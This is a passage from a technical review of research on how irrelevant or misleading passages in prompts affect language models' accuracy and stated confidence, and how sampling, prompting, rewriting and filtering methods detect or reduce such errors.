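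The English Llama results show that the choice of confidence signal matters even when everything else stays the same. This choice may also explain how irrelevant text can raise a model's stated confidence percentage and still leave wrong answers with higher token entropy. Kim and Kang found that the token probability of a fixed answer depends heavily on the lead-in text, so there's no reason to expect a distractor to change both signals in the same direction.

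Liu and colleagues also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models of that size tend to state confidence close to 100% even without distractors, so a test may detect at most a small increase.

Finally, an average over all answers can't show how confidence changed on the ones that the distractor turned from right to wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla avoid this problem, but their measure is the most debatable. Fastowski and Kasneci come close by starting with questions each model had answered correctly, but they report averages for whole groups.

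### How often an error keeps its confidence

Nobody has measured how often irrelevant text turns a correct answer into a wrong one with confidence still above a fixed threshold, which is the rate that matters most to a user. That rate can't exceed the share of correct answers that turn wrong at any confidence. GPT-4o got 4.2 percent of its known questions wrong after a random fact, compared with 1.3 percent on a plain rerun. The random fact therefore caused a net loss of only about 3 correct answers in 100, and some of those errors may not have been confident. Mistral-7B lost 13 in 100 after a random fact and 48 after a false one. These results come from old models and one-sentence distractors, but they suggest that in strong models confident errors are a much bigger danger with false text than with irrelevant text.

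Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, sampled five answers per question from two complete retrieval systems. All five samples agreed on the wrong answer in 59 percent of the errors when the system used ordinary passage search, and in 42 percent when it looked up facts in a knowledge graph, a network of linked entities. The share for individual question sets ranged from 8 to 55 percent.

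Using agreement as the confidence signal would have given all of those errors full confidence. But the figures don't measure the effect of distractors. Julka treats them as an upper bound on errors caused by bad retrieval, since a model can also be unanimously wrong because of its training, and correct answers can be marked wrong. If the system drew twenty samples instead of five, the answers behind some of the unanimous errors would probably no longer all agree.

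The closest evidence for the leading models of 2026 is Sánchez's test with financial documents. Many wrong answers still had high confidence scores when the relevant information was mixed in with other files. The test doesn't show how many of the same questions were answered correctly, and with equal confidence, without the extra files.

The other recent results cover accuracy or confidence but not both. Rodionov and colleagues put Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems and found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 80.3 percent, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73.8 to 64.0 percent and it wrote half as much reasoning. Their main figures on stated confidence are for the older Qwen3-32B. Hsiao found that the predictions of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence more closely than earlier models' did, but didn't compare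 prompts with and without distractors.

An outsider could run the missing experiment on these models by asking each question with and without an irrelevant passage and recording the stated confidence percentage both times. For closed models that don't return token probabilities, researchers have to measure confidence through either stated percentages or repeated sampling. Irrelevant text raised the stated percentages in two of these studies.

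## Why repeated sampling and semantic entropy miss these errors

Repeated sampling normally gives a model the same prompt, with the same distractor in it, on every run, so all the answers can contain the same mistake.

### The two algorithms

Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Send the model the same prompt n times with the temperature above zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one.
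2. Take the final answer from each response and ignore the working.
3. Return the most common answer, with its share of the n votes as the confidence.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate semantic entropy as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.
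2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A language model makes the comparisons.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p over the groups.

For closed models that don't return probabilities, p can be each group's share of the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well. With natural logarithms, its entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

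Suppose nine of ten answers date the premiere of *The Magic Flute* to 1787 and one gives the correct year, 1791:

H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats

If nine answers gave 1791 and one gave 1787, H would still be 0.33, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. Self-consistency gives a confidence of 0.9 in both cases.

Semantic entropy is more useful when a model's wrong answers differ from sample to sample. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Five samples from a small Qwen model gave D, A, B, D and C, for an entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats), which is a clear warning. The token probabilities, however, suggested complete certainty about D. The two measurements probably used different sampling settings, since a model that certain would have answered D every time.

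### More samples of the same mistake

Suppose a distractor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 on every run, and the right answer, its only rival, has the other 0.4. For an odd number of samples n, the chance that the wrong answer wins the vote is:

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

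| Samples | Chance that the wrong answer wins (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 5 | 68 |
| 11 | 75 |
| 21 | 83 |
| 101 | 98 |

Extra samples take the luck out of the vote, and in this case the right answer could win only by luck.

The vote share and semantic entropy would still give some warning. With many samples, the vote share settles near 0.6 and the entropy near 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. This warning disappears only when the distractor pushes the wrong answer's probability close to 1. At 0.95, the entropy is about 0.20 nats and the wrong answer looks almost certain.

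Small samples can also make an uncertain answer look certain. As Julka points out, an answer with a probability of 0.7 will appear in all five of five samples about 17 percent of the time. It would almost never appear in all of 20 samples.

### What a fixed prompt leaves out

The law of total variance shows which part of the uncertainty these methods miss. Let q be the question and c the context, meaning everything else in the prompt. Let Y be 1 if a sampled answer is "1787" and 0 otherwise. Then:

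Var(Y | q) = E[Var(Y | q, c)] + Var(E[Y | q, c])

The term E[Var(Y | q, c)] is the within-context variance, the average variation among answers to the same prompt. The term Var(E[Y | q, c]) is the between-context variance, which measures how much the chance of answering "1787" changes from one prompt to another. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt estimates Var(Y | q, c) for that prompt, but not the between-context variance.

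For example, suppose a search engine returns one of two equally likely sets of passages, depending on small differences in the query. The model answers "1787" 95 percent of the time with the set that contains the passage placing the premiere in Prague in 1787, and 5 percent of the time with the other set. The within-context variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, for both sets. Each probability is 0.45 away from their average of 0.5, so the between-context variance is 0.45², or 0.2025. A system that searches once and then samples 20 answers can detect only the within-context variance, which is 19 percent of the total of 0.25.

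The between-context variance depends on which contexts are included and how likely each one is. In a word problem, the natural alternative is the same problem without the irrelevant sentence. For retrieved passages, there is no obvious list of alternatives. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every context, both terms are zero and sampling will not reveal the error.

Repeating the search for every sample helps only if the results vary. Julka shows that if a search returns one particular set of passages with probability α, repeating it can change the probability of any answer by at most 1 − α, compared with keeping that set fixed. In Julka's tests, repeated searches with an ordinary passage retriever returned nearly the same text each time. Two sets of results overlapped by 83 to 100 percent on average, depending on the dataset.

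Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein mutation and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of misconceptions in its training data, as well as systematic failures of reasoning.

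An error caused by a sentence about Maria's neighbour depends on an irrelevant detail, just as an error caused by the random seed does. But semantic entropy varies only the seed and leaves that sentence in place. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method without context passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Their average AUROC of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence about prompts that contain distractors. They suggest extending the method by rephrasing the input between samples.

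Semantic entropy can do badly when a model's errors are consistent, as with common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, with five samples per question. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares an answer only with the other answers the model might give. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, entropy is low.

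### When voting works

Voting helped a great deal on the word problems with one irrelevant sentence. Shi and colleagues compared a single answer from an OpenAI model with a vote among 20 answers from the same model. The last two columns show how many of the 100 base problems the model solved in every variant tested.

| Prompt | Single answer (%) | Vote (%) | Solved in every variant, single | Solved in every variant, vote |
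|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 | 88.1 | 6 | 30 |
| Subproblems first | 77.5 | 93.4 | 18 | 45 |
| Python program | 54.4 | 74.6 | 5 | 13 |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 29.0 | 64.3 | 1 | 1 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, voting raised accuracy on clean problems only from 95 to 96 percent, so a general improvement explains little of the gain on problems with irrelevant context. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of problem shrank from 22.6 points to 7.9.

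With chain of thought, at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7 percent of the problems. The vote was wrong for 11.9 percent, so in at least 97 percent of the voting errors, the model had answered correctly at least once despite the irrelevant sentence. A user might still have seen high confidence in some of these errors, because a wrong answer could get 95 percent of the votes even when one of the 20 answers was right. Shi and colleagues didn't report the vote shares.

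Even with voting, the best prompt failed on at least one variant of 55 of the 100 base problems. Some irrelevant sentences evidently made a wrong answer the most likely one, so more samples would not have fixed those cases.

Misleading passages made it much harder to recover the right answer by voting among sampled answers. When Zhou, Medina and Chawla drew 15 answers per question, the share that were right varied widely between questions if the model had no passage, but clustered near zero if it had a misleading one.

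Even when almost none of a model's answers are correct, the wrong answers may differ from one another. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading passages with a planted false answer. Of these, 59.6 percent repeated the planted answer, 36.2 percent gave some other wrong answer, and 4.3 percent were right. Repeated sampling might catch some of the other wrong answers if they also varied between runs on the same question.

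The unanimous errors in Julka's study are more direct evidence on agreement, and drawing more samples made surprisingly little difference to how common they were. With ordinary passage search on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts, 79 percent of errors were unanimous with five samples and 68 percent with 20. The 20-sample test used fewer questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In 86 percent of that test's errors, at most one of the 20 answers disagreed.

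One of Julka's questions asks which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the graph-based system answered Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, in all five samples. The only check that flagged this answer was one that compared it with the retrieved passages, which contradicted it.

Asking the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right can catch some errors that sampling misses. In a stress test on clinical questions, Julka turned off the graph system's backup searches, and the AUROC of a score based on the answers' spread fell to 0.23, which means wrong answers tended to agree more than right ones. The same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.89. But under normal conditions on 2WikiMultiHopQA, stated confidence scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the spread of the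 answers scored 0.69.

### Five rules for uncertainty after retrieval

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a system adds passages to a question. The axioms assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other. The last column gives the average semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, before and after adding passages. This version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities, so its values are on a different scale from those above.

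| Axiom | Answer | Passages | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Support it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| 3 | Changes | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| 4 | Changes | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| 5 | Stays the same | Are unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

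None of the seven estimators tested satisfied all five axioms. Four, including semantic entropy, use token probabilities, and three compare only the text of ten sampled answers. All seven generally satisfied axioms 1 and 3, where uncertainty should fall, and failed axioms 2 and 4, where it should rise. Results for axiom 5 were mixed. With Mistral-7B, every estimator passed on PopQA, but not on the other two question sets.

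Axiom 4 matters most for distractors, because the test applied it to questions where the answer went from right to wrong. The sampled answers usually became more consistent after this change. Semantic entropy rose, as it should, on only 29 percent of these questions in PopQA, 36 percent in Natural Questions and 55 percent in TriviaQA. Another estimator, which roughly counts the different meanings among the ten answers, fell from 2.6 to 1.4 on PopQA.

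These passages came from a real search, and not all of their text was irrelevant. The test also required an exact match with the correct answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been rewordings or refusals.

The results with deliberately irrelevant documents are harder to interpret. Llama 2's average semantic entropy on PopQA fell from 4.86 to 4.37 with an irrelevant document, but accuracy didn't improve. Entropy rose on the questions where the model's answer stayed the same, so it must have fallen on those where the answer changed. The irrelevant text may have made the model settle on new wrong answers. Alternatively, the model may have given similarly worded refusals each time, since a refusal also counts as a changed answer.

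The axioms are a poor guide when a passage is false. If the Prague passage makes a model change its answer from 1791 to 1787, the passage contradicts the old answer and supports the new one. Axiom 3 would then require uncertainty to fall, which would make the wrong answer look more reliable. Soudani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the passages are true, but passages given to a deployed system may be false.

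They also propose adjusting the uncertainty score according to whether the answer changed and how well the passages support the old and new answers. With their best support checker, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA. Such a checker can detect an answer that the passages don't support, but not an error that the model copied faithfully from a false passage.

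### Changing the passages between samples

Sampling from a fixed prompt can't reveal between-context variance, so the obvious remedy is to vary the prompt. In an invented example, a system retrieves five passages about *The Magic Flute*, and only one, about Prague, gives a date. The model gives the right date when no passage states one, but otherwise repeats the date in the passage. With all five passages in the prompt, all 20 samples give 1787, which is wrong, and semantic entropy is zero.

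Now the system removes one passage at a time and draws four samples from each of the five shortened prompts. The four prompts that still contain the Prague passage produce 16 answers of 1787, and the prompt without it produces four answers of 1791. The vote share for 1787 falls to 0.8 and semantic entropy rises to 0.50 nats. The within-context variance is still zero, but the samples now show a between-context variance of 0.16.

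Pooling the 20 answers loses most of this information. A vote share of 0.8 still suggests fairly high confidence, while the separate results show that the answer depends entirely on one passage. A system could flag that passage for checking, but the dependence doesn't prove that the passage is wrong. If the model hadn't known the date and the passage had given the correct one, removing it would have changed the answer too. And if two passages contained the same mistake, removing only one of them wouldn't change the answer.

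Changing the order of the passages wouldn't help here, because the Prague passage would still be the only one with a date. Reordering is more likely to help when the prompt contains both a gold passage and a distractor, and their positions affect which one the model follows. Jawad and Caragea's CaliDist method adds distractors, rather than removing passages, and checks whether the answer changes.

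Varying the prompt takes more compute than sampling from a fixed one, even with the same number of answers. A server can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result for every answer, but it has to process most of each altered prompt again. Removing passages one at a time from a list of 20 would require 20 different prompts.

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, tested a more elaborate version on systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. Their method, R²C, works like this:

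1. Run the system once and keep its answer, along with its reasoning and searches.
2. Change the run in one of three ways, chosen at random. Two of them apply at a random earlier step, where the model either rewords its search query or treats the information found so far as unhelpful and searches again. The third has the model check its final answer against a summary of the documents.
3. Let the system continue to an answer, which may be new.
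4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and use the share of answers that match the original as the confidence.

They compared R²C with other ways of drawing ten samples, across five systems and three question sets.

| What each sample repeats | Different documents retrieved per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reasoning after the last search | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| The whole run (self-consistency) | 15.4 | 0.74 |
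| The run from a random step onward | 16.4 | 0.77 |
| The run from a changed step (R²C) | 24.7 | 0.82 |

Methods that retrieved more varied documents were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. R²C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and question set. Semantic entropy, which uses the same kind of samples as self-consistency, averaged only 0.58.

Some of R²C's advantage may come from having the model criticize and check its own work, not from the extra documents. For one of the systems, checking the final answer worked better than the mixture of all three changes. The test also didn't include planted distractors or a separate count of errors caused by bad passages. The results support varying the context as a general way to find errors, but they don't show how many distractor errors the method would catch.

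R²C with three samples, or about 700 output tokens, did as well as self-consistency with ten samples, or about 1,700 tokens. The samples are independent, so a system can generate them at the same time.

Varying the passages can also fail completely. In the clinical stress test, Julka selected passages more randomly, which reduced the average overlap between samples from 67 to 29 percent, but the number of unanimous errors stayed at 24. All 24 came from questions for which the search had found no passages to vary, so the model answered from memory every time.

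## Prompts that tell the model to ignore distractors

Repeated sampling can at best reveal that a distractor has misled a model. A better prompt might keep the model from being misled, and the easiest change to try is adding a sentence that tells it some of the text doesn't matter.

Telling the model to ignore distractors can help in three ways. The model may get more answers right while its confidence stays the same. It may become less confident in all its answers. Or it may become less confident mainly in its wrong answers, which lets a user find them.

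On GSM-IC, a set of math word problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence, telling one model to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent. Nobody measured the model's confidence, but suppose it was 0.9 on every answer under both prompts. A user would then get about 22 confidently wrong answers in 100 instead of 28, and couldn't use the confidence scores to tell which ones were wrong. Most of the research on these prompts measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether they change the model's confidence or make it a better guide to which answers are wrong.

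### One sentence or one example

Shi and colleagues put two sentences at the top of the prompt. The first named the task, solving school math problems, and made no significant difference on its own. The improvement came from the second, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

They also tried teaching the model by example. Their normal prompt contained one solved problem, in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. In the altered version, Liz also has 4 peaches, which the solution never mentions. The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002 in percent and, in brackets, how many of the 100 base problems it solved in every variant.

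| Prompt | Chain of thought | Subproblems first | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.4 (6) | 77.5 (18) | 54.4 (5) |
| Ignore instruction | 77.8 (15) | 80.6 (25) | 56.7 (6) |
| Example with a distractor | 76.8 (14) | 80.7 (28) | 62.2 (9) |
| Both | 78.1 (17) | 82.8 (28) | 63.2 (12) |

With chain of thought, the irrelevant sentence had lowered the model's accuracy by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered about a quarter of that loss. Adding the example gained only another 0.3 points, so the two remedies probably fix many of the same errors. Voting among 20 samples did much better, at 88.1 percent, but requires the model to generate 20 times as many answers.

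On two problem sets without planted distractors, the remedies changed chain-of-thought accuracy by no more than 1.5 points in either direction. The instruction also helped a little when the irrelevant text occurred naturally. It added between 1 and 2.6 points on questions about football match reports, which contain many scores irrelevant to a given question.

Adding solved examples to a prompt can lower accuracy on problems that contain distractors. Replacing the single solved problem with four harder ones raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3 to 66.3 percent. But on the longer GSM-IC problems, with the ignore instruction in place, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 70.6 percent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the examples. A developer who tested the two prompts only on ordinary problems would have chosen the one that is easier to distract.

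The instruction also did less for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model gained 2.9 points with chain of thought and 0.4 when it split the problem into subproblems. Even eight solved examples did not prevent errors on problems with Mirzadeh and colleagues' harder clauses, such as the one about small kiwis.

### Naming the irrelevant part

"Ignore irrelevant information" leaves the model to work out which information that is. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, have the model work that out first. One of their problems states that Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall, that he grows 6 inches, and that Mary is 5 feet tall, and asks for Steve's height in inches. Their method, I³C, has four steps:

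1. Split the problem into separate conditions and the question.
2. Use a small language model to score how similar each condition is to the question and to the other conditions. Any condition that scores below 0.5 on either measure becomes a suspect.
3. Ask the large model, for each suspect, whether it is relevant to solving the problem.
4. Put the replies into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant conditions, and have the model solve the problem.

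In the example, step 2 flags Mary's height, but it also flags the 6 inches that Steve grows, which are needed to get the answer of 72 inches. Step 3 has to restore that fact. A system that deleted the least similar sentences would have removed it.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo and handwritten examples, I³C raised accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 points on two samples of GSM-IC problems. It also raised accuracy by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 9.2 on a set of competition problems, where irrelevant conditions are much less common. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from making the model consider each condition before calculating, which would help even without a distractor. With a stronger version that also picks confusing problems as examples, the model reached 96.0 and 94.1 percent on the two GSM-IC samples. Wu, Shen and Jiang measured only accuracy.

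### Rewriting the prompt

All of these methods leave the distractor in the prompt, where it can still affect every token the model writes. Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of Meta proposed taking it out. Their method, which they describe in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, calls the same model twice:

1. **Rewrite.** The model receives the full text with an instruction to extract the part that is "related and useful" for answering the question. It returns the useful context and the question under separate labels.
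2. **Answer.** The model receives only the rewritten text and answers from that. The original is gone.

In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy and Mary has 10 more than three times as many. An irrelevant sentence says that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it dropped the sentence about Max and correctly answered 25.

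On GSM-IC problems whose added sentence was on the same topic, rewriting raised the model's accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent. The gain was about 12 points when the added sentence was chosen at random. Telling the same model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy, unlike in the earlier test. The two experiments used different models, and Shi and colleagues also included a solved example in most of their prompts, while Weston and Sukhbaatar included none.

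They also tested rewriting on trivia questions that included a user's opinion about the answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For example, the user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The correct answer is Keanu Reeves. The table shows results on 200 prompts.

| What the model answers from | Correct (%) |
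|---|---|
| Question with the opinion | 62.8 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 |
| Original and rewritten text together | 74.5 |
| Rewritten text only | 80.3 |
| Question without any opinion | 82.0 |

An instruction did help here, but even with it, the model was right only 38 percent of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer, compared with 82 percent when it saw no opinion. "Let's think step by step" made results worse.

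Neither experiment measured confidence. A successful rewrite should restore the confidence the model would have had on the clean question, including any overconfidence, because the second call receives nearly the same text.

### When the rewrite deletes a needed fact

Rewriting has a failure that an ignore instruction doesn't. In the soap problem, where the correct answer is 48 dollars, suppose the model removes the neighbour and the other mention of months along with her:

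- **Original:** Maria's bar of soap lasts her 2 months. She spends 8 dollars per bar. Every 10 months, her neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer. How much will Maria spend on soap in a year?
- **Rewrite:** Maria spends 8 dollars per bar of soap. How much will Maria spend on soap in a year?

A careful model would point out that the problem omits how long a bar lasts. A less careful one would assume a bar a month, multiply 8 by 12 and answer 96 dollars, the same wrong answer that the distractor produced. It may well be more confident in 96 than it was before, because the shorter problem has only one number and an obvious calculation to do with it. Sampling 20 answers from the rewritten text wouldn't help, since the text lacks the fact that all of them need. Making a new rewrite for each sample might help if some of the rewrites kept the two months.

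Weston and Sukhbaatar anticipated that a rewrite could lose information, so they also tried keeping the original text next to it. That version scored 74.5 percent on the trivia questions. The opinion was still in the prompt, and the model still followed it some of the time. Deleting text risks losing evidence and keeping it leaves the distractor in place, and in that test keeping the distractor lowered accuracy more. But a trivia question usually needs no evidence besides the question itself, which makes it an easy case for deletion. I³C looks like a reasonable compromise in theory, because it keeps the whole problem and labels the parts, but neither paper compares the two methods.

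The model has to copy out everything it keeps, which takes time when the input is long. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes cut a long text off before the end, though they didn't measure how often.

### Related passages

An irrelevant detail in a word problem, such as a shoe size, is fairly easy to ignore after a warning that it might be there. In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the same remedies on passages much more closely related to the question.

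One question asks where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, and the expected answer is New York City. The researchers wrote or collected distractors at three levels of relatedness. The unrelated passage is about C. J. Bonaparte, who lived in Baltimore. The partly related one joins a paragraph about Erving to one about Baltimore. The related ones link Erving directly to Baltimore, for example by describing a memorable game he played there. None of the distractors gives his birthplace. The model then chose among the answer it had given from memory, the distractor's answer, and "I'm not sure".

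These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on one of the two question sets, with a single distractor and no helpful passage.

| Distractor | Chose the distractor's answer (%) | Chose "I'm not sure" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5.5 | 72.3 |
| Partly related | 10.0 | 59.2 |
| Related | 22.5 | 28.3 |

As the passage became more closely related to the question, the model made four times as many of these errors but chose "I'm not sure" less than half as often. This is a bad trend, even though the option is only a crude measure of confidence. With the unrelated passage, the model chose "I'm not sure" far too often, since it had already answered these questions from memory.

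For the test of remedies, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo seven passages at once. Five were distractors, three of them related, and two supported an answer. The results were poor:

- "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information" helped only marginally.
- "Let's think step by step" made the model worse. It tended to build a chain of reasoning from the misleading links.
- Worked examples, with each passage labelled relevant or irrelevant, increased the share of answers that followed a distractor.

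The failure of the examples is the most surprising of these, because a single example about peaches worked so well on arithmetic. Perhaps a model can learn to skip a stray number by copying an example, but has to actually read a passage about Baltimore to judge whether it answers a question about a birthplace. The examples also add more irrelevant text to the prompt.

The prompts may have had few errors to fix, though. In a similar test with three related distractors and one helpful passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the distractor's answer only 5.5 percent of the time on one question set and 1.6 percent on the other. The multiple-choice format also showed the model the wrong answer, and when it could answer freely, the 5.5 percent rate fell to 2.7 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on worked examples or step-by-step reasoning here, but weaker evidence that telling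 the model to ignore distractors is useless. Wu, Xie and colleagues did not measure calibration.

### Reasoning models and longer distractors

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and a reasoning model might make better use of advice about its input. *Lost in the Noise* tested this on NoisyBench with three open reasoning models, using Corpus-in-Context prompting, a format meant to help a model find and use the right documents in a large collection included in its prompt. The table shows how much this format changed each model's average score.

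| Model | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −2.7% | −6.2% | +2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +3.4% | −27.4% | +128% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.1% | −1.6% | +1.6% |

Seven of the nine changes are small and go in both directions. The two large changes are both in the DeepSeek model's scores and are mostly due to the benchmark's use of the harmonic mean. The model's ordinary mean fell by 9 percent with random chat and rose by 24 percent with hard negatives.

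Even the 24 percent figure is misleading. With the prompt, scores rose from 51.0 to 83.1 on self-awareness and from 41.0 to 80.6 on survival instinct, two datasets of questions about the model's attitude to itself. The prompt slightly lowered the total across the other nine datasets.

One fairly consistent gain does not show in the averages. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the prompt added 4.5 to 6 points in all three models when the distractor was a hard negative. Corpus-in-Context was designed for a task close to this one. A prompt can evidently help with a particular kind of task, but the results give no reason to expect it to help with distractors in general.

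The same researchers tried three methods of "context engineering", in which a language model manages what goes into the prompt. GEPA repeatedly revises the instructions, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a memory of useful notes, and Agentic Context Engineering organizes the context as a playbook. None of them improved performance much with any of the three kinds of distractor. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information that the task needed. The model that manages the context reads the same distractors as the model that answers, so it can make the same mistakes about what is relevant.

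The comparison of prompts in *Lost in the Noise* covers only task scores, not confidence.

### What a prompt does to confidence

Liu and colleagues ran the only known test of whether advice about distractors improves calibration. Their "noise-aware" prompt is much more detailed than an instruction to ignore distractors. The model has to label each passage in turn as highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant. It then follows rules for which passages to trust and when to fall back on its own knowledge, and gives an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

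They compared this with a plain request for an answer and a percentage. Each question came with three passages, and a language model wrote the noise. The table gives averages over four question sets.

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, noise-aware | AUROC, plain | AUROC, noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.605 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.730 | 0.697 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.657 | 0.615 |
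| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.654 | 0.571 |

ECE fell in all four models, so the percentages moved closer to the models' actual accuracy. But AUROC rose only in Llama. In the other three, the percentages became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who used those three models' percentages to decide which answers to check would have been better off with the plain prompt, even though the noise-aware prompt improved ECE, the more commonly reported score.

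The pattern was similar with passages from two real search systems. With those tests included, ECE fell in all 12 combinations of model and passages, and AUROC fell in 8. Llama was the only model whose AUROC rose every time, and with one of the search systems it rose only from 0.641 to 0.644.

ECE may have fallen because the models answered more questions correctly or because they stated lower percentages. The published results don't include accuracy for this prompt, so the cause isn't clear. A prompt that only told the model to analyze the question step by step had already lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.366 to 0.335, so the rules about passages account for only the last 0.012. In the two DeepSeek models, the step-by-step prompt raised ECE, and the rules seem to have made more difference.

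The improved scores are still bad, with an average gap of more than 30 points between stated confidence and accuracy. All four models are small, and nobody appears to have run this comparison on a leading model of 2026, although it requires only the text of the replies.

Other prompts have improved calibration more, but they weren't tested with distractors. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model plays a game in which it states its confidence and receives a score for each answer. Later prompts then begin with a summary of how over- or underconfident it was. Across four models and three benchmarks, this cut average ECE by 58 percent. Hsiao's warning about past overconfidence also narrowed the gap, in a task where models judged other texts.

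A confidence correction learned on questions without distractors may be too small for questions with them. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time, and the summary teaches it to state 80 percent instead. If distractors then lower its accuracy to 60 percent, it is still overconfident by 20 points. To do better, it would have to recognize which prompts contain a distractor likely to mislead it, and the results with related passages suggest that this is the hardest part for models.

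## Filtering passages and declining to answer

A warning about distractors relies on the model to ignore them. A developer can instead add a separate step that removes poor passages before the model reads them, checks whether the passages are enough to answer the question, or withholds an unreliable answer.

Suppose a search on the premiere of *The Magic Flute* returns a page about sourdough, a page about the opera's cast, and the false page that gives 1787. A filter should easily remove the sourdough page, and a sufficiency check should detect that the cast page has no date. The false page is hard for either step to catch because it is on topic and gives a date. A filter can also discard evidence needed for the answer, and a system that withholds answers can withhold correct ones.

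### Filtering by entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. Natural language inference (NLI) models are small models that judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, used one to filter passages for Llama 2 13B:

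1. Llama answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without.
2. The NLI model estimates the probability that the passage entails the first answer.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise it uses the answer from memory.

In one example, the question is who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*. Without a retrieved page, Llama correctly answered Steve Burton. It got the question wrong when the search returned a page about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper. Since that page doesn't support any answer about who plays Jason, the filter should reject it, and the system should use Llama's original answer.

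The table gives scores out of 100 with the top Google result and with a random passage.

| Question set | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
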